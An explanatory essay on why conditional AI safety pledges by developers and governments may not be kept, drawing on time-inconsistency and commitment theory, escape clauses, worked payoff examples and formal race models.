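# Time inconsistency and the credibility of conditional international AI commitments

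## What a conditional AI pledge is and how it can fail

A conditional AI pledge, or if-then commitment, is a promise to take a stated action if an AI system reaches a stated level of danger. These promises usually come from companies that build AI models and sometimes from governments. The action may be to add safeguards, withhold a model or stop developing it. Companies began to publish such promises in 2023, and sixteen of them signed a common text at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Most of the promises concern models that did not exist when the companies made them, so the companies gave up little at the time but may have to make large sacrifices to keep their word. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which arises when a promise that was sensible to make is no longer in the promiser's interest when it falls due.

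### One commitment taken apart

In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Holden Karnofsky described the general form of a conditional AI pledge, an idea he had worked on in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to do so. Most of the burden comes from this delay.

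In Karnofsky's worked example, an amateur who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon normally needs an expert adviser. A capable enough language model might take the expert's place, which would greatly increase the number of people able to make one. Karnofsky sets a threshold for this risk, which he calls a tripwire. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes thresholds as "pre-defined points above which additional mitigations are deemed necessary". A model reaches Karnofsky's tripwire when it can advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky gives rough numbers in his notes. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a "substantial" chance might mean more than 10%. He doesn't specify how much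 damage counts as catastrophic.

Developers cannot directly test whether a model would enable novices to build a biological weapon. The ideal test would give determined novices the model, basic equipment and an instruction to build the weapon, then compare them with a group that had no model. Because that would mean making and releasing real weapons, developers need substitutes. They can give volunteers laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert play a future model over a chat channel to learn where advice helps most. The most common method in 2024, asking the model questions about biology and chemistry, was much simpler. A poor score on an easy exam is good evidence that a model is far from the threshold, but a good score is weak evidence that it has the ability, so easy tests become uninformative as models improve and approach the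 point where the pledge applies. For this reason, Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model does well even on these, he argues, its developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous ability.

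Tests can underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. They may miss abilities that better prompting or further training would bring out, or the model may pass because it memorised similar problems. Developers can allow for underestimates with a buffer, by acting when tests suggest that the threshold is near. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of the effort put into training) and aimed for a safety margin of about sixfold, so that the company would stop slightly before its models became dangerous.

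The example requires two safeguards for any model past the threshold. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the weapons advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. Either safeguard would achieve little without the other, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Both safeguards are defined by their results, so someone has to judge whether particular measures achieve them. One method is to have a dedicated team try to break the protections and to approve them only if the team fails.

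Under Karnofsky's commitment, a developer that cannot provide these safeguards may not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, the developer would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs, because if it trains past the threshold, it already has weights that it cannot keep safely.

Under the voluntary pledges, the company itself runs the tests, interprets the results and judges its own safeguards. Karnofsky mentioned some partial checks, including reports to the board of directors and planned outside audits, but he thought that in the long run if-then commitments would depend on qualified independent auditors and on regulation. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, found that the published frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack independent audits or clear decision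 authority.

Karnofsky also suggested that an early voluntary pledge could contain an escape clause, a provision that releases the pledger in stated circumstances. He thought complete enforcement would be extremely hard, and that partial enforcement could hold back careful developers while careless ones rushed ahead. In his version, the company "may cease adhering to these commitments" if an actor who does not follow them is close to building more capable models. An escape clause that depends on rivals' conduct in this way is a competitor clause. He also reproduced a longer and much more demanding wording by METR. It would require the company to have strong reason to think that others were moving ahead with comparably dangerous models, and to have exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. The company could then continue scaling while working with governments to limit scaling by every developer,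 including itself. It would also ask the US government for input and tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

Under the short wording, a company only has to point to a rival to be released from its pledge, whereas METR's wording requires it to admit the danger. Karnofsky hoped in 2024 that neither wording would matter soon, because the few developers likely to build the next generation of models had all shown interest in such commitments. But if each of them has a competitor clause and doubts that the others will keep their commitments, the clauses could release them all.

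### Who has made such pledges

Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a beta of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. These documents, known as safety frameworks, set thresholds and tie safeguards to them. The early ones differed in firmness, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer. OpenAI rated capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. It would deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would develop further only those that scored high or below. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build outpaced its ability to comply with its safety procedures. Google DeepMind wrote that it would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning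 tests, and it did not yet specify which safeguard applied at which threshold.

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, among them Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The full text, in AGORA's unofficial archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to setting thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It must assess whether a model has breached these thresholds, and must have a process for developing or deploying the model further only if the company judges that the remaining risk would stay below them.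 "In the extreme", the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the thresholds.

Those last words are about as strong as a voluntary promise can be, but much of the rest of the text leaves decisions to the companies. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and estimates the remaining risk itself. Its approach "may evolve in the future", provided that it explains the change in public. At Seoul, the signatories mainly agreed to write a pledge with some minimum contents by the next summit, in France in early 2025. They did accept one condition that helps outsiders, which is that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

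Governments promised less. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations agreed at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, including for models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. The agreement commits them to work on the "if" of a conditional pledge but not to any particular "then", and governments have since acted independently of it.

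In December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek, which makes its model weights available for download, published a framework that TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) summarises. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it places a model in one of three tiers for each area by comparing it with existing models. DeepSeek may release the weights of a model weaker than the strongest open-weight reference. A model that matches or exceeds the reference needs further analysis, mitigation and approval, and in the top tier DeepSeek may not publish weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below its red lines. Whenever another developer releases the weights of a stronger model, the lower threshold rises and DeepSeek can release more without extra steps, so the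 threshold functions partly as a competitor clause.

### Time inconsistency and credibility

A hiker decides at breakfast to turn back at two o'clock if she has not reached the summit, so that she is off the mountain before dark. At two she is twenty minutes from the top, the sky is clear and another party is still climbing ahead of her. Turning back was part of the best plan at breakfast, but it no longer seems the best choice. Time inconsistency is this gap between the best plan someone can make today and what they will prefer when the time comes to carry it out. It does not require bad faith, since the hiker meant to turn back when she made the plan.

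Some changes of mind, however, are sound responses to new information. If she had learned at noon that the sun would set two hours later than she thought, she would have had good reason to extend her deadline. But she could have known at breakfast that turning back would be hardest with the summit in sight. A developer that loosens its rules may likewise have either kind of reason. Evidence that a danger is smaller than the company feared is a good reason to move a threshold, but the company could have foreseen the expense of a pause when it made the promise. Outsiders often struggle to tell which reason led to the change, because a company under commercial pressure can usually find some new evidence to cite.

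Credibility is the degree to which others have good reason to expect a promise to be kept when keeping it means giving something up. Sincerity helps but is not enough, as the hiker's case illustrates. Those who need to judge credibility are the people who would act on the promise, such as a rival deciding whether to hold back too, or a legislator wondering whether voluntary pledges make a law unnecessary.

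### Breach, revision and non-declaration

Conditional pledges fail in three ways, and they leave very different traces.

**Breach** occurs when the condition holds and the pledge is in force, but the promiser ignores it. For example, the original sixteen signatories had a duty to publish a framework by the French summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list that already included twelve published frameworks, named four signatories as having published none: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Anyone could check that promise because it had a date and a visible product. A breach of a promise to stop is harder to catch, since outsiders must first learn that a model has reached the threshold.

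**Revision** means rewriting the pledge before the action falls due, so that not acting no longer breaks it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, and version 3.0, of February 2026, altered the pledge to pause. Rewriting is not a failure in itself, since the Seoul text allows it and new rules can be stricter than old ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported a rewrite in August 2026 along with costly new monitoring. A revision counts as a failure of the pledge when the new text requires less at the point where the old one would have required action.

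In **non-declaration**, the promiser keeps the pledge on paper but never admits that the model has met the condition. A company whose model passes every biology test might reply, perhaps correctly, that the tests are too easy to prove anything. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that vague thresholds "leave a lot of room for interpretation" once easy tests stop being informative. According to Anthropic's 2024 documentation for its Claude 3 models, a pass on its misuse tests would have started a discussion with experts about whether the model posed a true risk "or the thresholds are too conservative". Claude 3 stayed below the thresholds, so no discussion was needed. The procedure was reasonable given how crude the tests were, but it left the final interpretation to the company that a pause would hurt.

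Non-declaration is the hardest of the three to document, and companies' safety frameworks make it harder. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of them and concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether companies have kept them. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025), which summarises work for the International AI Safety Report, likewise notes mixed implementation and commitments that are hard for outsiders to verify.

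### Thresholds from 2023, models from 2026

In 2024 Karnofsky wrote that even the best models did not seem close to his threshold or to the others that people had proposed. That was no longer true two years later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this and called Astra the first model that the company had placed at that level. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. On 5 November, OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to a second model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber,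 which specialises in discovering software vulnerabilities and testing how attackers could use them. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* notes that the model's predecessor was rated only High.

OpenAI publicly declared a threshold, but what it required is less clear. The December 2023 rule stopped further development of models above "high", but it applied to their scores after safeguards, so a model with critical abilities could still pass if its protections were good enough. OpenAI has since updated the framework. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was pacing its work, which included pausing internal training and holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI itself judges whether a model meets those standards. Its Safety Advisory Group may review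 the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

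## Theory: why a promise made in good faith may not be kept

### Houses on the flood plain

Other people act on a public pledge before it falls due, whereas no one else relied on the hiker's plan to turn back at two o'clock. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that this reliance is enough to make someone later want to drop the plan that was best when they made it.

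Kydland and Prescott used the example of a flood plain. Society does best if nobody builds houses there, but once houses are built, the best course is to protect them with dams and levees, despite the expense. If people believed a government announcement that it would never build levees, they would live elsewhere and the government would never have to choose. But a sensible buyer knows that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be the better choice. So people build the houses, the army's engineers build the levees, and society ends up worse off than if the plain had stayed empty.

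The problem arises even when everyone reasons well. Kydland and Prescott stressed that the government is not short-sighted, since it weighs the whole future each time it decides. But nothing makes a later government consider how the expectation of its decision affected what people did earlier. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that this is surprising because the problem occurs even in a society of identical households with identical tastes, where there is no conflict of interest to explain it. The Nobel Prize (2004) committee, which honoured Kydland and Prescott partly for this work, described the problem as fundamental to many policy decisions, such as those on taxes and money.

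The general argument needs only two periods. People make early decisions x₁, the government later chooses a policy π₂, people respond with x₂, and social welfare S depends on all of these. A government that chooses π₂ when the time comes treats x₁ as settled. A planner who chooses π₂ in advance has to count one more effect:

∂X₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂x₁)

Here X₁ and X₂ describe how people's decisions depend on policy. The factor before the bracket measures how much people's early decisions respond to the policy they expect. The bracket measures how much those early decisions affect welfare, both directly and through later decisions. If either is zero, the plan that was best at the start is still best later; otherwise, it usually isn't. Kydland and Prescott call the policy that the government chooses afresh each time "consistent", which can be confusing because this policy is usually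 worse than the original plan.

For AI pledges, the factor before the bracket depends on whether anybody behaves differently today because they expect a developer to stop later. A legislator may shelve a bill, a cautious researcher may take a job at the company, and a rival may adopt a similar pledge. The developer gets all of these benefits before its model reaches the threshold, and it keeps most of them even if it then continues. Customers who doubt that a developer will ever pause plan their products around its next model, and lenders with the same doubt finance its data centres. Like the houses, these decisions make the promise more expensive to keep when the time comes.

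Societies do solve such problems. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, yet few people propose cancelling patents, because they can see that doing so would discourage future invention. Kydland and Prescott therefore recommended rules over case-by-case judgment. They wanted simple rules, so that any departure would be obvious, and they wanted the rules to be slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggested that new rules on money and taxes take effect only after two years.

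### Binding oneself

A government that foresees its own change of mind can try to remove the later choice. This idea is central to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling's study of bargaining. Someone can gain by giving up the option of backing down, because other people then have to plan around the threat or promise. The usual illustration is a general who destroys a bridge behind his army so that his soldiers cannot flee.

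The same logic applies to a government that limits its own power. Kydland and Prescott imagine a majority of workers who could vote to seize the wealth of the owners of capital. The workers may do better with a constitution that forbids this, because owners who feel safe will save more, and the extra capital raises wages. But the workers gain only if they adopt the constitution before they are tempted to seize the wealth.

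An AI developer has no obvious way to make a promise to stop irreversible, because it keeps its chips, staff and training code. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, explains how such promises can bind anyway. Governments can create and abolish central banks by decree, so something must deter them from abolition. Lohmann calls this deterrent an "audience cost", the penalty a leader suffers when people who watched the promise see it broken. Voters may remove the government, unions may demand higher wages because they expect inflation, and investors may move their money abroad. A promise therefore binds only as far as some audience can notice a breach and punish it. For a safety framework, that audience might consist of regulators, employees, customers or other developers, few of whom can see inside the company.

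### Rivals without a sheriff

States have a harder version of the problem, because no court or police force stands above them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) reasons that because war is costly to both sides, there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fight anyway is what he calls a commitment problem, in which at least one side would have an incentive to break the settlement and the other side knows this.

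Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers in a town without an effective sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a duel. They could agree to leave each other alone, but neither can make the promise believable. When people deal with each other repeatedly, the threat of losing future cooperation often deters cheating. It does not protect the gunslingers, because the victim of the first betrayal may not survive to retaliate.

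He also makes the point with numbers. Two states divide something worth 1. State A wins a war with probability p_f if it attacks first and p_s if it has to defend, and fighting costs A c_A and B c_B. A keeps the peace only if its share is at least p_f − c_A, and B only if A's share is at most p_s + c_B. A division can last only if the advantage of striking first, p_f − p_s, is no larger than the combined cost of fighting. Suppose that A wins 60% of the time if it attacks and 40% if it defends. If war costs each side 0.15, any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 will hold. If war costs each side only 0.05, A insists on at least 0.55 but B will concede at most 0.45, so no division will hold. An even split would still be better for both than war if someone could enforce it.

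Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first had often ruled out every deal, even in 1914. He thought it more often narrowed the range of possible deals and made other disputes harder to settle. The range of possible agreements to pause AI development similarly shrinks as the lead that a secret defector could gain during the pause grows.

Fearon thought shifts in power were a more common cause of war. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. Its declining rival may attack now, even if it does not expect an invasion, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once it is weaker. Before 1914, Russian leaders might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Austria-Hungary would have had no way to hold a stronger Russia to that promise. Fearon thought such a deal was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

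In these cases both sides understand each other's motives perfectly, so openness about intentions will not be enough to make AI commitments credible. If a leading country pauses, a rival cannot easily guarantee that it will still want the pause once it has caught up. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's argument to claim that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches artificial superintelligence. That claim is much stronger than the one needed here, since rivals who would never go to war over AI may still refuse to stop first.

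Fearon found indivisible prizes a less convincing explanation for conflict, because states can usually compensate each other, take turns or even draw lots. Powell (2006) went further and argued that disputes over such prizes are really commitment problems. On this view, even though only one country can be first to build a decisive AI system, two countries could agree to share its benefits if the loser could trust the winner to do so.

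Companies within one country are better placed than states to make credible promises, because their legislature could enforce them. The voluntary pledges described above mostly have no such enforcement.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer promises to stop work for six months if a model reaches a dangerous threshold. The figures here are invented, and each compares stopping with continuing. On the day of signing, being believed is worth 15 to the developer, perhaps because a legislature drops a stricter bill. The developer will lose 12 by stopping. If its rival also stops, the developer will gain 10 from the harm the pause avoids.

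At signing, the plan is worth 15 − 12 + 10 = 13, so the developer can make the promise in good faith. At the threshold, the developer already has the 15 and will keep it whether or not it stops. Stopping is now worth −12 + 10 = −2, so the developer does better by going on.

If the legislature foresees this, it will not believe the pledge, and the developer will not get the 15. A penalty of slightly more than 2 for breaking the promise would lead the developer to stop, so the legislature could believe the pledge and the plan would again be worth 13. The developer would never incur the penalty, so it should want one, which is Schelling's point about binding oneself.

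The result depends on how much of the harm the developer would bear. If the pause saved the developer more than 12, it would stop without a penalty as long as its rival stopped too. The temptation to break the promise is greatest when a disaster would mainly harm outsiders.

The calculation changes if the rival goes on. The developer then loses a further 30 as the rival overtakes it. The harm that its pause avoids falls from 10 to 2, because the rival's model creates much of the same danger. Stopping is now worth −12 − 30 + 2 = −40. If the developer has to choose without knowing what the rival will do, and thinks that the rival will stop with probability q, the expected value of stopping is

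q × (−2) + (1 − q) × (−40) = 38q − 40

so the penalty for breaking the pledge has to be at least 40 − 38q.

| Probability that the rival stops (q) | Expected value of stopping, after signing | Penalty needed for the pledge to be kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −21 | 21 |
| 0 | −40 | 40 |

When the developer goes from being certain that its rival will stop to thinking the odds are even, the penalty needed to make it stop rises about tenfold, though the model is just as dangerous as before. Assurance, or justified confidence that the rival will stop too, can therefore replace much of the penalty. A later section covers devices that increase assurance or the penalty.

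Suppose the rival has made the same pledge and has the same payoffs. Both go on if the penalty is below 2, and both stop if it is above 40, whatever each expects of the other. Between 2 and 40, each does best by doing what the other does. With a penalty of 20, for example, a developer loses 20 by going on. By stopping, it loses 2 if its rival also stops and 40 if its rival goes on. Both stopping and both going on are therefore equilibria, meaning neither side can gain by changing its own conduct alone. At that penalty, each developer stops only if it thinks the other is more than about 53% likely to stop, so one pair of developers could stop while another pair with the same pledges and penalties goes on.

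Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would miss the better outcome if coordination were their only problem, because they could simply talk. Schelling had suggested that each side's fear of the other's fear might keep them from reaching it, but Fearon notes that Powell argued in 1989 that no such spiral of fear occurs between rational adversaries. Talk may help AI developers less than Fearon's remark implies, because a developer that plans to continue still gains if its rival stops, and so has a reason to promise restraint whether or not it intends to keep the promise. Experiments can test how much promises change people's expectations in practice.

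In this example, an honest pledge can also fail even if the danger does not change. A developer that means to keep its word will sign only if it thinks its rival is at least 66% likely to stop, because otherwise the 15 does not cover the expected loss. If it signs when that probability is 90%, the penalty needed is 5.8, so an actual penalty of 10 is enough. If the probability falls to 50% before the threshold arrives, the penalty needed rises to 21 and the developer continues instead of stopping.

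### The case against rigid pledges

The argument so far favours promises that are as binding as possible, but many economists who accept Kydland and Prescott's reasoning object to rigid rules, because no one can list in advance every circumstance in which a rule will do harm. Lohmann gives the example of a central bank that must hold inflation at 2%, which is sensible in normal years but not during a bank run, a natural disaster or a war. She argues that policymakers do not even know which events to assign odds to, and that their models of the economy will probably turn out to be wrong. When France tied its currency to Germany's, it could not plan for German reunification. After reunification, German interest rates served German needs, which may have justified France in leaving the peg.

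The objection is at least as strong for AI. People set thresholds for models that did not yet exist, using tests they knew were crude, so some of those thresholds are probably too high or too low. A rigid pledge can also fail to serve its purpose. In the worked example, a penalty of 50 would make a developer stop even if its rival continued. The developer would lose 40 and avoid harm worth only 2 to it. Even someone who cares only about safety might dislike that result if the developer that stopped was the more careful of the two.

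Governments may also decline to sign rigid commitments. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) argues that policymakers are reluctant to make strong exchange-rate commitments largely because abandoning them carries a greater penalty. In trade, *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) claims that many agreements would never have been politically possible without some way out.

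Flexibility also has drawbacks. Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues find in *Monetary Policy without Commitment* that, in their model economy, a central bank that cannot commit does much worse than one that follows an inflation target. The practical question is therefore how to allow exceptions only when they are justified, and not merely convenient.

Lohmann offered an answer in 1992 with a model of monetary policy. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but it can dismiss or overrule him if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times, even with an election approaching, the penalty outweighs any gain from interfering, so the banker holds inflation down. When an extreme shock makes overruling him worthwhile, he anticipates this and gives way just far enough to prevent it. The government gets its exception without having to dismiss him.

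This arrangement needs an audience that can tell a good excuse from a bad one. From 1973, according to Lohmann, Germany's central bank announced a target for the money supply every year and regularly missed it. It explained each miss to the economists, bankers and unions who followed it closely, and its reputation did not suffer. A mass electorate can impose a heavier punishment but is worse at judging excuses. French voters, she thought, would have punished their government for leaving the German peg, whatever its reasons.

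### When an escape clause strengthens a pledge and when it empties it

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, two governments promise each other low tariffs, but in every period unexpected political pressure tempts them to protect some industry. An escape clause lets a government do so temporarily if it accepts a penalty, such as lowering another tariff to compensate its partner. If the gain from protection is smaller than the penalty, the government keeps its promise. If the gain is larger and the penalty is bearable, it protects the industry, accepts the penalty, and returns to the agreement in the next period with its reputation intact. If the penalty is too high, a severe enough shock drives the government out of the agreement for good. If it is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement requires little of them.

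Without an escape clause, cooperation in the model lasts only if the largest temptation is smaller than the discounted value of all later cooperation. A government that counts next year's gains at 90% of this year's values future cooperation at nine times its yearly benefit, while one that counts them at 50% values it at only one year's benefit. A developer that expects someone to win the AI race soon resembles the second government. Rosendorff and Milner find that even impatient governments can cooperate if the agreement has an escape clause, but they will tolerate only a lower fee for using it. By the same reasoning, impatient developers can probably sustain only a pledge with a low exit fee.

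Experience with trade rules broadly fits the claim about fees. Governments invoked the escape clause in the GATT, the main postwar trade agreement, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used its rules against "dumping", or selling abroad at unfairly low prices, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. The escape clause required compensation or exposed the user to retaliation, and it demanded stronger proof of injury than the anti-dumping rules did. Negotiators later made the clause cheaper to use by suspending the right to retaliate for three years, and they banned one alternative, informal deals in which exporters agreed to limit their sales. The figures are only suggestive, because other researchers attribute the low use of the American version of the clause to its lower chance of success, which Rosendorff and Milner regard as a consequence of its cost.

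This history suggests that an official escape clause matters only if it is the least burdensome way out. Developers can also use revision or non-declaration, and if either is less burdensome, they have little reason to invoke the clause, however well designed it is.

Suppose that each developer in the worked example can see what the other is doing before it decides. A competitor clause, which releases a developer without penalty if its rival actually goes on, then cuts the necessary penalty to just over 2, because the pledge binds only when the rival has stopped. This strengthens a modest pledge, which no longer needs a penalty of 21 or 40. But the bad equilibrium remains possible at any penalty, because if both developers go on, each releases the other. An unconditional penalty above 40 would have stopped both.

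A competitor clause does harm if the developer has to decide whether to keep its promise before it can see whether its competitor's conduct triggers the clause. If the chance of that is even, the developer expects to be excused half the time, so the penalty needed to make it keep its promise doubles from 21 to 42. The clause therefore helps only when developers can observe each other.

If outsiders can't check the rival's conduct, the developer may also falsely claim that the rival is continuing. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) studies a similar problem in trade, where each government knows the political pressure on itself but not on others. In the example, the false claim gains the developer 2, so a fee of 10 for using the clause would deter it while still letting a developer escape a loss of 40. Karnofsky's short competitor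 clause has no such fee, but the admission of danger in METR's wording works as one.

An escape clause strengthens a pledge if it depends on an event that others can verify and the pledger does not control, if the penalty for using it is larger than the gain from an ordinary temptation but smaller than the loss from leaving altogether, and if the pledge resumes afterwards. Someone also has to report that the pledger has used the clause and borne the penalty, a role Rosendorff and Milner give to international institutions. A clause makes the pledge empty if using it carries no penalty, if the pledger alone decides when it applies, or if its condition is likely to hold whenever the pledge would bind. In a close race between several developers, "a rival is continuing development" may well be such a condition.

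Trade is an imperfect guide to AI commitments. Rosendorff and Milner observe that arms control treaties rarely allow temporary suspension, although some allow withdrawal after notice. They attribute this to domestic pressure that is weaker and more predictable than in trade. Reversibility may matter more for AI. A government can lower a tariff again after a year, but a developer that has released a dangerous model's weights cannot take them back. An escape clause is therefore safer in a promise to pause training than in a promise not to publish weights.

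### Telling learning from time inconsistency

A pledger may depart from its promise because the promise was flexible or because it was empty, and the departure alone doesn't show which. Lohmann makes this point about the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments on condition that they reform their economies. Many borrowers fail to comply, which might mean that the conditions adjust sensibly to circumstances or that no audience cares enough to enforce them. Four questions help distinguish a change of mind due to learning from one due to time inconsistency.

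1. Did the new information concern the danger, or only the cost of restraint? If the developer in the example learns only that a pause would cost 20 instead of 12, it has met the temptation that the pledge was supposed to withstand. News about rivals is harder to classify. It raises the cost of stopping and lowers the harm that stopping avoids, but the developer's own model is no safer.

2. Could the pledger have foreseen the change at signing? Anyone could predict in 2023 that some rivals might not join in, and a pledger that cared about this could have written an escape clause with a price. A surprise discovery about how models work is a better excuse. But developers could also foresee that their tests would improve, so a predictable change is not necessarily a bad one.

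3. Did the change come as the threshold neared? A developer has little to gain by loosening a rule that will not bind for years, and much to gain the month before it binds. Timing is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the most informative tests also come late, when a model is close to the dangerous capability. A late change supported by new test results deserves more trust than one supported by arguments that were available at signing.

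4. Who approved the change, and by what procedure? An executive who would bear the cost of a pause has the same incentive as the company. Approval counts for more if it comes from people who do not share that incentive, who saw the evidence and who could have refused. Public reasons and a delay before the new rule takes effect also help, since they give outsiders time to object while the old rule still applies. Kydland and Prescott allowed faster changes in an emergency, so it also matters who may declare one.

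## Formal race models and experiments on conditional promises

In the worked example, each developer made a single decision and had to guess its rival's choice. Real rivals interact repeatedly, watch each other and adjust. Some models of AI races include these repeated interactions, and at least one lets developers sign safety pledges. Experiments test whether promises change what people do by putting volunteers in small versions of the same dilemmas, usually for real money.

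### A race in which developers can sign a safety pledge

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who compete over many rounds to dominate a market. In each round, a developer works either safely, which costs c and moves it forward one step, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it forward s steps (s > 1). The two share a small benefit b each round in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize B. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its earnings.

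In the paper's main example, c is 1, b is 4, s is 1.5, B is 10,000 and the race lasts about 100 rounds. If p is 50%, the formulas give these average earnings per round:

| A developer's choice | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Each developer earns more from unsafe work whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both worked safely. With these numbers, developers end up working unsafely against their joint interest when p is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range they work safely without any pledge, and below it unsafe work earns more even for the two combined.

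Han and colleagues then let the two developers pledge in advance to work safely, with the pledge taking effect only if both sign. If one signs and then works unsafely, its partner can punish it by slowing it down, though this also slows the partner. Some developers never sign, and work either safely or unsafely. Others sign and then cheat, or keep the pledge but leave punishment to others. The most demanding strategy, which amounts to a pledge with a competitor clause and a penalty, is to sign, keep the pledge, punish cheats, and work unsafely against anyone who refuses to sign.

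The model has a population of 100 developers who do not plan ahead. They tend to copy whoever earns more, and occasionally try a strategy at random. When the risk is in the lower part of the middle range, the demanding strategy spreads. Two developers who follow it earn 51 each, and they lose nothing to a rival who refuses to sign, because they work unsafely against it too. At low risk most developers refuse to sign and work unsafely, and at high risk most work safely without signing.

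Whether cheats survive depends on how much punishing them slows the punisher. An honest developer moves at speed 1 and a cheat at 1.5. If punishment slows the cheat by 1 and the punisher by 0.3, the cheat continues at 0.5 and the punisher at 0.7, so the cheat loses the race. If it slows both by 1, the punisher stops while the cheat keeps moving, and some cheats persist. An outside institution can avoid this problem by punishing cheats itself, but safety improves less if it slows them by only 0.5, which leaves them as fast as an honest rival.

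Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary commitments lead to good outcomes in every short race they consider. This conclusion depends on their assumption that a disaster harms only the developer who caused it. At a 30% risk of disaster, two unsafe developers earn 53.9 each and two safe ones earn 51, so the unsafe race counts as better for society in the model. If the disaster also harmed outsiders, letting developers decline to sign would be much less attractive. In the model, each partner also sees every unsafe round, and neither can rewrite the pledge or dispute that a round was unsafe. The model therefore covers only breach, one of the three ways a pledge can fail.

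### How much time a rival has to respond

Firms may also slow down without any pledge, if each expects the other to respond to what it does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that continually choose how fast to advance, from 0 to a maximum of 1, while safety research advances at a steady speed g. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. Each firm's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Both firms do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if

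λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where λ is a measure of the average risk from racing, and the right side is the extra profit growth that both firms give up by slowing down.

Even when this condition holds, the firms may race, because each also cares about its position relative to the other. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual restraint from a level start is not, while at high risk the reverse is true. In between, the firms may end up in either, as in the stag hunt described above, and a pledge might help by making each more confident that the other will hold back. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but in the version where risk rises steadily with the gap, the racing equilibrium remains even when safety research is almost as fast as development.

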